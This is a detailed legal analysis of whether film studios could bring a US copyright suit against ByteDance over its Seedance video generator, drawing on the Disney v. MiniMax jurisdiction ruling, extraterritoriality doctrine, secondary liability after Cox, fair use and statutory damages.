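The studios relied on Rule 4(k)(2) from the start and pleaded a wide range of contacts between MiniMax and the US. According to *Disney v. Minimax*, MiniMax distributed Hailuo through Apple's and Google's app stores, both run from California, and so accepted California jurisdiction in its agreements with them. It sold subscriptions in US dollars and processed the payments through Stripe, a San Francisco company. It also advertised to Americans on social media and held a "meetup" with fal.ai, a Californian AI company.

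Some of the studios' allegations seem modeled on *Will Co.* MiniMax used Cloudflare, another San Francisco company, for content delivery, and the studios alleged that each video an American subscriber generated left a copy on a nearby server. Hailuo's terms of service invoked the protection of US copyright law and sent disputes to US federal courts or the courts of Singapore. The studios treated that disputes clause as consent to be sued in America.

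All this made a strong case against the company running Hailuo abroad, which appeared to be Nanonoble. Apple's store listed Nanonoble as the app's developer, and the website's payment page named it as the recipient. SXJT was harder to bring before a US court because it was in Shanghai and could attribute the American business to its affiliate. The studios alleged that Nanonoble acted as MiniMax's agent and under its control, but they would have to prove this.

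The April motions followed the same division. The Chinese company argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, while Nanonoble disputed the copyrights in the characters, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). Loeb & Loeb, however, attribute the jurisdictional objection to both defendants. MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the studios replied that MiniMax should not be able to "wish away" the claims.

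Blumenfeld denied the motions on 22 May. No state had general jurisdiction over the defendants, so the judge considered their contacts with the whole country. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge held that an application to the US Patent and Trademark Office to register MINIMAX for use in the United States was enough by itself for an initial showing of jurisdiction. Blumenfeld also allowed the infringement claims to proceed.

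The MINIMAX trademark applications mattered more than the app, even though the app had paying American customers. SXJT had filed the applications itself, so it could not blame Nanonoble for them, as it could for the app store listing. A US trademark is useful only in the United States, so applying for one is a deliberate choice. The applications also stated an intention to use the name there for AI services, streaming video and film production, which is close to the business the studios were suing over. A US application covering unrelated products would have had nothing to do with the claim.

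### How secure the trademark reasoning is

The ruling is provisional. When a judge decides a jurisdictional motion on written materials alone, the plaintiff needs to make only a *prima facie* showing, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in Gor Gevorkyan's case. That means presenting facts that would establish jurisdiction if true. Blumenfeld noted that the record contained "competing evidence" that the court had to resolve in the studios' favour "at this stage", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). If SXJT keeps contesting jurisdiction, the studios will eventually have to prove that the facts are more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence).

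SXJT also has a respectable legal argument that applying for a trademark should not expose it to a copyright suit. The application doesn't copy a film or deliver a video, and a company may file one years before it sells anything. Federal trademark law lets a foreign applicant name someone in the United States to accept legal papers, but only for proceedings affecting the mark, which suggests Congress saw the application as a fairly narrow connection with the country. If an application exposed a company to any suit about the same line of business, cautious foreign companies would stop applying.

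Another American ruling supports the studios, though its facts favored jurisdiction more strongly than those in the MiniMax case. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that Polygroup Macau had registered the mark Summer Waves in the United States, and that the court reasoned that a foreign company purposefully takes advantage of American law when it seeks and obtains American property. Polygroup's sister companies had also sold hundreds of products under the mark through major American retailers, whereas in the MiniMax case an application alone was enough.

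The outcome looks more likely to survive an appeal than the trademark theory behind it. If a higher court rejected that theory, the studios could still rely on the subscriptions, the advertising and the Cloudflare servers, provided they could link SXJT to them. Blumenfeld's decision binds no other court, so a judge in another case could disagree with it. The Ninth Circuit would not normally review his decision until the case ends.

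The defendants preserved their objection to personal jurisdiction by listing it as a defence in their answer to the complaint, alongside fair use, according to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*. They also filed unusual counterclaims, arguing that Disney accepted Hailuo's terms of use when it tested the service before suing, and therefore broke a contract or has to indemnify them. Disney denies that any contract exists. In an update later in the summer, Williams reported no notable developments and no ruling on the counterclaims.

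The counterclaims could weaken the jurisdictional defence. A defendant can generally bring counterclaims without giving up an objection it has already raised. But these counterclaims depend on Hailuo's terms, which the studios had already cited as consent to suit in US federal courts. If the terms bind Disney, SXJT will find it awkward to explain why the forum clause does not bind whichever company is enforcing them.

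### Which ByteDance company to sue

A studio suing "ByteDance" would have to choose among many companies, and it would face a different problem with each.

| Company | Based in | Role | Main difficulty for a studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Ltd. | Cayman Islands | Parent of the group | A holding company that may have done little itself |
| Beijing Douyin Information Service | Beijing | Main Chinese operating company | Service through the Ministry of Justice; few American contacts of its own |
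| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Beijing | Cloud platform that offers Seedance in China | The same |
| Bytedance Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Listed developer of CapCut, which includes Dreamina | Probably did not train the model |
| BytePlus Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Sells ByteDance's cloud services and models abroad | The same |
| ByteDance Inc. | Delaware and California | American subsidiary | Easy to sue, but perhaps not responsible for Seedance |

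A studio would be sensible to name several ByteDance companies as defendants and use the evidence to establish what each one did, as the studios did with MiniMax. The Cayman parent is an attractive target because a plaintiff's local agent can usually deliver papers to its registered office there, without the long wait for China's Ministry of Justice. But courts treat a parent and its subsidiaries as separate companies unless they are separate only on paper, so a studio would have to show that the parent itself directed Seedance's development or release.

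That may be possible. In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss a patent suit against Lenovo Group, the computer maker's Hong Kong parent. Lenovo Group had argued that it was a separate company and did no business in the United States. The plaintiffs alleged that it had acted with its subsidiaries to put infringing products on the American market, according to Fish & Richardson's *Texas Round Up September 2025* (2025). There, too, the plaintiffs had to make only an initial showing.

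ByteDance Inc., the US subsidiary, is at home in California, so courts there have general jurisdiction over it and could hear any claim against it. But that doesn't make it liable for what its parent or sister companies did. The studio would still need evidence that it helped to build, market or run the model. ByteDance's Seed team, which developed Seedance, has laboratories in the United States as well as in China and Singapore, so it would help to know where the people who worked on the model were based.

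TikTok is a less useful target than it looks. On 22 January 2026, three weeks before the launch of Seedance 2.0, a new company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC took over much of the American app, including data protection, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance's own companies still handle TikTok's US advertising, e-commerce and marketing.

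The joint venture is an American company that a studio could easily serve and sue. But it did not train Seedance, and ByteDance owns less than a fifth of it and could plausibly deny that it acts as ByteDance's agent. This matters if Seedance reaches Americans through TikTok. *字节跳动与美国电影协会签署AI版权协议* (2026), an August article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, describes the app as one of the ways ByteDance offers its video and image models. A studio complaining about a video made inside TikTok would first have to establish whether the joint venture or a ByteDance company supplied the tool.

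### If ByteDance offers Seedance only in China

Suppose a studio had sued the Beijing developer in mid-February, when authorised users were in mainland China. The viral clips would have been poor evidence of jurisdiction because users had posted them on X, and a court looks at the contacts that the defendant itself created with the forum. The Supreme Court required this in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), and also held that harm to a plaintiff who lives in the forum is not enough. The studio therefore couldn't have relied only on damage to its business in Burbank.

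The trade in ready-made accounts has the same weakness, because the resellers created those contacts. The position would change if ByteDance's records showed that it knew it was serving Americans, for instance because it logged their locations and kept generating videos for them. Those facts would resemble the ones in *Briskin*. A studio could ask for jurisdictional discovery, a limited exchange of evidence about the defendant's contacts, but the judge may refuse if the request is based on a hunch.

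Netflix's allegation about the *Bridgerton* hashtags would help more, because it concerns the company's own marketing. BytePlus exists to sell ByteDance's technology outside China, so an English-language post on its official account was presumably meant for foreign customers, but those customers could have been in Singapore or Brazil. Unless BytePlus was also selling Seedance to Americans or inviting them to sign up, a post anyone could read is weak evidence that it targeted the United States.

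After the MiniMax ruling, a studio's lawyers should also search the American trademark register for Seedance and check who filed any application. If the company that built the model filed it, the filing could itself count as a contact with the United States, as SXJT's did. If a separate brand-holding company filed it, the developer could still make the argument that SXJT lost.

ByteDance's best reply would be that its many other American contacts concern other products. Specific jurisdiction depends on the claim, and a studio suing over Seedance isn't suing over TikTok. ByteDance could make this argument even though the group has had offices, employees and well over a hundred million TikTok users in the United States, and took its challenge to the law against TikTok to the Supreme Court.

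*Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) strongly supports ByteDance. People from other states sued a drug company in California over Plavix, a blood thinner. The company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California, but these plaintiffs had not bought, taken or been injured by the drug there. The Supreme Court held that the California court had no jurisdiction over their claims. Those sales were at least of the product the plaintiffs were suing over, whereas TikTok is a different product from Seedance.

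The studio's best answer would be to connect its claim over training to TikTok's American business, for example by showing that ByteDance trained Seedance on videos it collected from American TikTok users. In February, though, the studio could only have guessed that this had happened. Without such a link, or a useful trademark filing, a suit against the Beijing developer would probably have failed on jurisdiction.

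### If ByteDance offers Seedance to Americans

Once Americans can generate Seedance videos in CapCut, a studio can copy much of the MiniMax complaint. CapCut is in the American app stores, and if ByteDance charges American subscribers for the videos, it is knowingly choosing to do business with people in the United States. Courts have found jurisdiction on weaker facts. In 2024, the federal appeals court in New York found jurisdiction over Zembrka, a foreign online seller, because a New York customer could place an order on its website and receive a confirmation email, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Second Circuit Clarifies Showing Necessary to Satisfy New York's Long Arm Statute* (2024).

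ByteDance's reply about other products would then be much weaker. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford argued that its local business had not caused the claims because it had sold the two crashed cars in other states. The Supreme Court held that a strict causal link was unnecessary, because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in the states where the accidents happened. A studio could likewise argue that American subscriptions to Seedance are sufficiently related to its claim over an infringing Seedance video, even if they did not cause the infringement.

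ByteDance would also be unlikely to succeed in arguing that an American trial was unreasonable. It has experienced American lawyers and has itself sought relief from American courts. A judge might give some weight to China's interest in regulating a Beijing company, but probably not enough to outweigh the US interest in what that company sells to Americans.

Choosing a defendant would still be difficult. Bytedance Pte. Ltd. develops CapCut, which puts it in much the same position as Nanonoble, so jurisdiction over it should be easy to establish. The Beijing companies could argue, as SXJT could, that the American business belonged to a Singapore affiliate. The studio would need evidence that the Beijing companies controlled the release or ran the model for American users. That includes evidence of which company's servers produce the video when someone in Chicago types a prompt into CapCut,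 and of who decided to accept the request.

The Ninth Circuit looks at a defendant's contacts at the time of the events behind the claim, so a later American launch would not create jurisdiction over a clip that someone in Shanghai made in February. A studio could still sue over videos that Americans generate after the launch.

The claim over training is harder, because the training came before any American launch and may have taken place entirely in China. A court needs personal jurisdiction over each defendant for each claim. But under pendent personal jurisdiction, which the Ninth Circuit adopted in *Action Embroidery v. Atlantic Embroidery* (2004), a court that has jurisdiction over one claim may also hear another against the same defendant if it arises from the same core of facts. A studio would argue that Seedance can draw Spider-Man for an American subscriber only because ByteDance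 trained it on Spider-Man. A judge who accepted that argument could hear both claims against the developer, but jurisdiction over ByteDance would not make American copyright law apply to copies it made in China.

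## Which acts US copyright law reaches when a model is built in China

A studio suing in Los Angeles under US copyright law has to identify an infringing act in the United States, and the copying for training may have happened entirely elsewhere. If ByteDance copied *Iron Man* onto a server in Beijing, it may have infringed Disney's copyright in China, but that copy did not infringe the US copyright merely because Disney is an American company that loses money in California.

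### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out two steps for applying this presumption. A court first asks whether Congress clearly extended the statute to conduct abroad. If it did not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The claim can proceed if it did and fails if it did not, regardless of where the defendant's other conduct took place.

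*Abitron Austria v. Hetronic* (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an Oklahoma company that makes remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from its former foreign distributors for trademark infringement. The distributors had sold their copies mainly in Europe, but Hetronic argued that the foreign sales counted because they had effects in the United States. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, held that the infringing conduct itself, using the mark in commerce, had to take place in the United States. The other four justices would have counted foreign conduct likely to confuse American consumers.

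*Abitron* is a trademark case, but its reasoning makes it very hard for a studio to argue that harm to Hollywood makes training in Beijing an infringement of US copyright.

Courts generally agree that the Copyright Act does not apply abroad, so the first step is seldom in dispute in copyright cases. The parties argue about the second step, specifically where someone copied, distributed or performed the work.

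### How courts apply the test to copyright

The Ninth Circuit's main precedent is *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), a dispute over videocassettes of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*. MGM/UA, acting in the United States, had authorised foreign sales of the cassettes. Section 106 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do certain acts and "to authorize" them. The court, sitting *en banc*, held that authorising an act from within the United States does not infringe if the act itself takes place entirely abroad. So even if a ByteDance manager in California had approved the training in China, the approval alone would not infringe Disney's copyright.

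*Spanski Enterprises, Inc. v. Telewizja Polska, S.A.*, a 2018 opinion by Judge Tatel, dealt with material sent into the United States from abroad. Poland's public broadcaster had given Spanski, a Canadian company, the exclusive right to show its programmes in North and South America. The broadcaster's website was supposed to block viewers there, and each episode was set to "minus America" by default. Employees in Poland removed the block from 51 episodes, and Spanski's lawyers watched them in New York. The broadcaster argued that it had done nothing in the United States.

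The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument. Performing a film means showing its images, and the broadcaster had shown them on American screens. Tatel therefore reasoned that the infringing performance took place in the United States, even though the uploading did not. Otherwise, pirates could escape American copyright law by moving their servers abroad. Disney was among the companies that filed a brief supporting Spanski.

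*Spanski* was decided five years before *Abitron*, and a defendant could argue that the broadcaster's only conduct was in Poland and that the images on American screens were merely its effect. But the decision probably still holds, because showing the images is the conduct that the Copyright Act reserves to the owner. *Spanski* does not bind courts in California, although the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Allarcom v. General Instrument* (1995). It held that US copyright law did not apply to an American company's broadcast into Canada, because any infringement was complete only when Canadians received and viewed the signal.

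Under the predicate-act doctrine, a copyright owner can also claim profits the infringer made abroad if they came from an infringement in the United States (the predicate act). In *Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* (1998), a news agency had copied footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots in New York and sent it to subscribers in Europe and Africa. The Ninth Circuit let the owner seek the foreign profits because they came from the New York copy. The Fourth Circuit adopted the doctrine in *Tire Engineering v. Shandong Linglong* (2012), a case against a Chinese tyre maker over stolen blueprints.

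Under this doctrine, if ByteDance made a training copy of *Iron Man* on an American server and then used it in Beijing, Disney could seek a share of what Seedance earned in China. Disney would have to show that the earnings came from that copy, which is much harder for one film among many in a training set than for news footage that an agency sells directly.

Holbrook (2025), in *Copyright Extraterritoriality*, argues that lower courts have applied the two-step test inconsistently and kept older doctrines without properly reconciling them with it. He would limit the authorisation right to cases where both the authorisation and the infringing act occur in the United States, and would have courts reconsider, if not reject, the predicate-act doctrine. He criticises that doctrine most strongly, because it allows recovery for conduct abroad that American law does not prohibit. In response, a studio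 would cite *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that a patent owner could recover foreign profits lost through an infringement in the United States. However, that case concerned patents and the owner's own losses.

### Five acts involving one film

ByteDance has not confirmed that it trained Seedance on *Iron Man*. If it did, and users then asked for clips of the character, Disney's position under US law would depend on whether its claim concerned the training or the clips.

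| Act | Infringing act in the United States? | Who committed it | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance copies the film onto servers in China for training | No | ByteDance, in China | Well settled |
| ByteDance downloads the film from a US server | Possibly | ByteDance | Unsettled |
| Seedance generates a clip for a user in Shanghai | No | ByteDance or the user, in China | Well settled |
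| Seedance generates a clip for a user in Los Angeles | Yes | ByteDance, the user or both | Fairly settled on place, unsettled on who is responsible |
| The Shanghai user posts the clip on X | Yes, if Americans watch it | The user; ByteDance only if secondarily liable | Fairly settled for the user, doubtful for ByteDance |

**Copying onto servers in China.** Reproduction happens where someone makes the copy. If every training copy was made in China, Disney has no US copyright claim over the training, whether a judge applies *Subafilms* or the newer test. *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that Nanonoble, MiniMax's Singapore affiliate, cited *Subafilms* for this argument.

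A studio would do better to challenge the facts than the law. If someone at ByteDance's US laboratories stored part of the training set on a local server, that copy would have been made in the United States. The studio could also argue that the trained model itself contains copies of the films, so ByteDance makes another copy whenever it installs the model on a US server. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a federal judge in California let artists pursue a similar theory about an image generator but did not decide whether it was correct.

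Foreign developers cannot count on having a training claim dismissed early. In April 2026, Getty Images' suit against Stability AI Ltd., a British company, largely survived a motion to dismiss in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs for training. The judge decided only whether Getty's allegations were sufficient and did not rule on proof of where Stability made the copies.

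When a computer in Beijing downloads a film from a server in Virginia, the lasting copy is in Beijing. ByteDance would argue that the download therefore takes place in China. Disney would reply that the server in Virginia had to read and send the file, perhaps making temporary copies, and that ByteDance caused this by requesting the file.

In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a case about source code that a Chinese radio maker had taken from Motorola, the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected copyright damages for Hytera's foreign sales because Motorola had not proved an infringing act in the United States. The location of the server was crucial because Hytera's engineers had worked in Malaysia, where Motorola also had a server. Films present the same difficulty, because streaming services keep copies around the world, and a downloader in China may well get the file from Singapore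 or Tokyo.

A studio might avoid the question of where the copy was made by suing over how ByteDance obtained the film. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. In *Cadence v. Yunjing*, decided in March 2026, Chinese robot vacuum makers had allegedly used cracked design software from a website outside the United States. Cadence's software had reported more than 200,000 unauthorised uses. The makers argued that the relevant access control was on their own servers in China.

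The judge applied the two-step test and found a domestic violation. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, she reasoned that the access control included a licence file that Cadence kept in California, so the circumvention took place there. The post endorses the result but calls it sweeping, because an owner could gain worldwide protection by running part of its access control through an American server.

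By that reasoning, if ByteDance bypassed a streaming service's encryption and part of the system was in California, a studio could sue even if the downloaded film went straight to Beijing. The studio would need evidence that ByteDance had bypassed the encryption. *Cadence* is also only a trial court's decision, and it concerns circumvention rather than copying. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge in New York let Sony Music pursue a related claim that the AI music company Udio had bypassed YouTube's protections against "stream ripping". Udio had argued that YouTube's system only controlled copying. This matters because section 1201 forbids circumventing access controls but not the act of circumventing copy controls.

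If a user in Shanghai generates a clip on servers in China and the finished video stays in China, no one has infringed a US copyright, even if the character is American or the clip might compete with a Marvel film. Disney would have to sue under Chinese law.

When a user in Los Angeles generates a clip, Disney has a good argument that the infringement happens in the United States even if the server is in Singapore. The user can save a copy in Los Angeles and sees the images there, much as Spanski's lawyers watched Polish television in New York. If American servers also store copies of the videos, as the studios allege of Hailuo's videos in *Disney v. Minimax*, making those copies is reproduction in the United States, and a studio would not have to depend entirely on *Spanski*.

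It is less clear whether ByteDance or the user makes the clip. Many courts require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, which roughly means causing the copying rather than just supplying a system that someone else uses. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that cable customers, not the cable company, made the recordings on a remote video recorder, because the customers pressed the button. ByteDance could similarly argue that users who type "Iron Man" into Seedance make the resulting clips.

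Tatel rejected a version of this defence from the Polish broadcaster. The Supreme Court had held in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) that a company could publicly perform television programmes even though its equipment responded automatically to viewers. But the broadcaster had also chosen and uploaded the 51 episodes, whereas ByteDance does not choose which clip a user requests. The studios can answer that ByteDance chose the training material and that its model, not the user, generated the armour. They seem to have prepared for this dispute in their MiniMax complaint, which alleges that the company's own "selection" of copyrighted works makes it a direct infringer.

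Showing a clip to only one person may also not count as a *public* performance. Disney could prove public performance more easily if the service showed the clip to everyone, as Hailuo allegedly did with users' videos on its Explore page. Disney could also avoid the problem by relying on reproduction and distribution instead.

An American who used a ready-made Chinese account in February is a harder case. The Polish broadcaster warned that a website could become liable if an American bypassed its territorial block. Tatel did not decide that question, but suggested that the website might have other defences, including that its conduct abroad was not a close enough cause of the American performance. This defence would be stronger for ByteDance if it had tried to keep foreigners out than if it had knowingly served them.

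**Posting the Shanghai clip on X.** A user in Shanghai who posts an Iron Man clip for Americans to watch probably infringes in the United States. Tatel cited *Crunchyroll v. Pledge* (2014), in which a federal court in California held that someone in the United Kingdom who uploaded television episodes could be liable because the site had transmitted them to American viewers. Many of the viral clips that alarmed Hollywood were posts of this kind.

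ByteDance is much harder to hold liable than the user in Shanghai who posted the video, because ByteDance generated it in China and did not choose to post it. The studios would have to prove secondary infringement by ByteDance. But the user may be anonymous and have nothing in the US worth seizing.

### Secondary infringement after *Cox*

A studio that sues ByteDance over a user's infringement must first show that the user infringed US copyright. It therefore cannot hold ByteDance secondarily liable for a clip that someone generated and watched only in Shanghai. Infringement is easier to show for the Los Angeles user and the post on X, but since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, the studio must also prove more about what ByteDance intended.

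The Supreme Court held that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner must prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it, so ByteDance's knowledge of the Iron Man clips would not be enough. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026).

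Liability for providing a service tailored to infringement is narrow. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a service is tailored to infringement if it is not capable of substantial noninfringing uses. That phrase comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for its Betamax video recorder because people could use it lawfully. Seedance also has lawful uses, such as making a video of a figure skater, so ByteDance would normally win this argument if the court looked at the whole product.

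*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* gives plaintiffs a way to target a specific tool rather than a whole product. Authors alleged that the chipmaker NVIDIA had distributed code for downloading and extracting files of copyrighted works. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the court looked at those scripts, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and let the claim proceed. A studio could try the same approach if ByteDance had offered, for example, a template for making Marvel fights, but an ordinary text box would not be enough.

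The *Nazemian* court also allowed a claim of inducement and held that advertising is only one example of it. But Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026) reports that another court relied on *Cox* to dismiss a separate inducement claim, which the publisher of Eminem's early songs had brought against Meta. That court held that inducement is not a cause of action of its own. A cautious studio would therefore plead contributory infringement and present the inducement as evidence for it.

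Midjourney, an American AI image generator, relied on *Cox* to try to narrow the studios' case against it. In August 2026 Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal replied that the ruling does not bar claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. That seems right, since inducement is one of the two grounds for liability that the Supreme Court expressly kept.

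*Cox* also did not change the law on vicarious liability. This form of secondary infringement requires the right and ability to control the infringing activity and a direct financial benefit from it, but not an intent to encourage it. The appeals court had already rejected vicarious liability against Cox because its subscribers paid for internet access whether or not they infringed. The operator of a video generator is in a different position, because it controls what its model produces and may charge for each clip. *Disney v. Minimax* describes a price of 25 credits for a six-second Hailuo video and says the service already blocks violence and nudity. If ByteDance charged Americans similarly, its weak safeguards would matter more for vicarious liability than for inducement.

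### What the MiniMax ruling held

In May 2026, Judge Blumenfeld let the studios pursue direct and secondary claims against MiniMax over both training and output. The defendants had argued that the studios did not plausibly allege registered copyrights in the characters, as distinct from the films and series they appear in. The court rejected this argument based on *Towle*, the Batmobile case, according to Loeb & Loeb. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026) reported that the opinion reproduced an image of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO as an example of the alleged infringement.

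Nanonoble also argued that the studios could not rely on the output they presented, mainly 52 videos that their own lawyers had generated with Hailuo, because an owner cannot infringe its own copyright. Disney may copy its own characters, but Hailuo generated these videos, and the lawyers' tests can show what the service does for other people. The court found that the samples "plausibly" established that Hailuo readily produces infringing images, according to Loeb & Loeb.

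*Spanski* helps the studios because the broadcaster lost even though, as LexBlog notes, the only evidence of American viewing came from the plaintiff's own lawyers. A studio suing ByteDance would still be wise to collect clips made by ordinary American users. A jury may be less impressed by a video that a lawyer obtained with an elaborate prompt, and such a video does not show how often real users infringe.

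The standard for comparing the clips with the originals may also change before trial. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear a case in which it will probably rewrite its test for substantial similarity, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026*. A new test would matter more for clips of a superhero who only vaguely resembles the original than for the "near perfect likenesses" that the studios attribute to Hailuo.

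The ruling would be weak authority against ByteDance on training. Nanonoble had argued that the training took place outside the United States, and the judge let the training allegations proceed anyway, but neither Loeb & Loeb nor Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports a holding that US copyright law covers training abroad. Bloomberg Government quoted the judge as complaining that the defendants' arguments "miss the forest", which suggests that he was looking at the complaint as a whole. At this stage he had to accept the studios' plausible allegations as true, and a direct infringement claim that was plausible because of the output could go ahead without a decision on each training copy. MiniMax can raise Nanonoble's argument again once there is evidence of where it trained the model.

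The inducement ruling is more useful because it rests on specific conduct. MiniMax had used the studios' characters in its own advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the service with those characters. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". The court found that advertising of this kind was enough to plead contributory infringement.

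### Whether Seedance has similar advertising

Of the allegations in the studios' letters to ByteDance, Netflix's about the #Bridgerton tags comes closest to describing something like MiniMax's advertising. Even if Netflix is right, a hashtag, unlike a tutorial, does not show people what to type, and evidence about one series would not prove that ByteDance induced infringement of Iron Man or SpongeBob.

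The audience matters too. An advertisement on a Chinese app for a service open only in China mainly encourages people to make clips there, which US copyright law does not prohibit. A post by BytePlus, which sells abroad, would help the studio only if it could connect the post to infringement by users in the United States.

Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* argued that MiniMax's slogan, "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", could expose the company to liability under Supreme Court precedent. The slogan alone is ambiguous, because users could also make original films with such a tool. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court found that file-sharing companies had induced infringement where they had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for music piracy. It treated their failure to develop filters as further evidence of intent,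 but noted that this could not establish liability without other evidence. Seedance's missing safeguards could therefore strengthen a case based on ByteDance's marketing, but would not be enough on their own.

In a lawsuit, a studio could ask for internal marketing plans, messages to paid influencers and any suggested prompts in the app. Without such evidence, the studio would be safer relying on a direct infringement claim for clips that ByteDance delivered to American users.

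### Fair use

If a studio proves that ByteDance copied films in the United States, the company can still argue that training was fair use, an exception that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. American courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found some training to be fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though Copyright Alliance's *Mid-Year Review* describes their orders as conflicting at times. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware had rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the defendant had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and an appeals court agreed to hear the case, according to Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (January 2026)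 still called fair use the central issue, and MiniMax has since pleaded it as a defence. The studios have a stronger case than the writers who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, who did not show that the models gave users substantial copies of their books. A generator that produces Iron Man on request looks more like a competitor to the original, and a ruling that training is fair use would not automatically excuse those clips. ByteDance does not need the defence for training copies it made only in China, because US copyright does not cover them.

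## Damages, injunctions and evidence when the defendant is in China

A studio that overcame all of these defences could ask for money, an injunction or both. Money is easier to win, but a company of ByteDance's size would fear an injunction more.

### Damages and profits

A successful copyright owner can claim its actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or it can choose statutory damages instead at any time before final judgment.

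Actual damages cover the owner's own loss. A studio would struggle to show that people skipped a Marvel film because they had seen a 15-second clip, so it would probably claim the licence fee that ByteDance should have paid. A market for such licences exists. Disney had become the first major licensing partner of OpenAI's Sora, The Decoder reported in February in *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters the company*. But Disney had also invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, so the deal doesn't give a simple price for a licence.

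To claim profits, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. Under the U.S. Copyright Act's *Chapter 5*, the infringer must then prove its expenses and the share of the profit that came from something other than the copyrighted work. But the Ninth Circuit requires a link between the revenue and the infringement, so Disney could not simply present ByteDance's total turnover. A subscriber who makes a figure-skating video and an Iron Man video pays one fee for both, and ByteDance would argue that very little of it was for Iron Man. If the service loses money, there may be no profit to claim.

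Statutory damages avoid these problems. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025) sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The February letters would be evidence of wilfulness. An infringer with no reason to suspect infringement may pay as little as $200 per work, but Copyright Alliance says this reduction is unavailable if the work carried a proper copyright notice, as studio films do. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for offering such awards, and complain that the law gives hardly any guidance on where in the range an award should fall.

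The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. Under section 412, the owner can get statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if it registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work. Large studios routinely register their films, so these rules would be a problem mainly for unreleased material or an episode they overlooked.

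If a studio proves that ByteDance infringed 100 registered works, statutory damages would range from $75,000 to $3 million, or up to $15 million if the infringement was wilful. These limits are the same whether Seedance users generated one clip from each work or a million.

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts ByteDance's 2025 revenue at $186 billion, or about $21 million an hour, so ByteDance would take in the full $15 million in roughly 42 minutes. The sum is slightly more significant relative to profit. *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) attributed a fall of more than 70% in net profit to spending on AI. If profit fell by that much from Sacra's 2024 figure of $33 billion, ByteDance still made up to $27 million a day. Sacra also expects ByteDance to spend about $23 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and $15 million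 is less than 0.1% of that.

A studio could raise its total damages by proving that more of its works were infringed. In *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton* (1997), the Ninth Circuit counted each episode of a television series as a separate work, and a jury later awarded $31.68 million for 440 episodes. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors came to $1.5 billion because it covered nearly half a million books at about $3,000 each.

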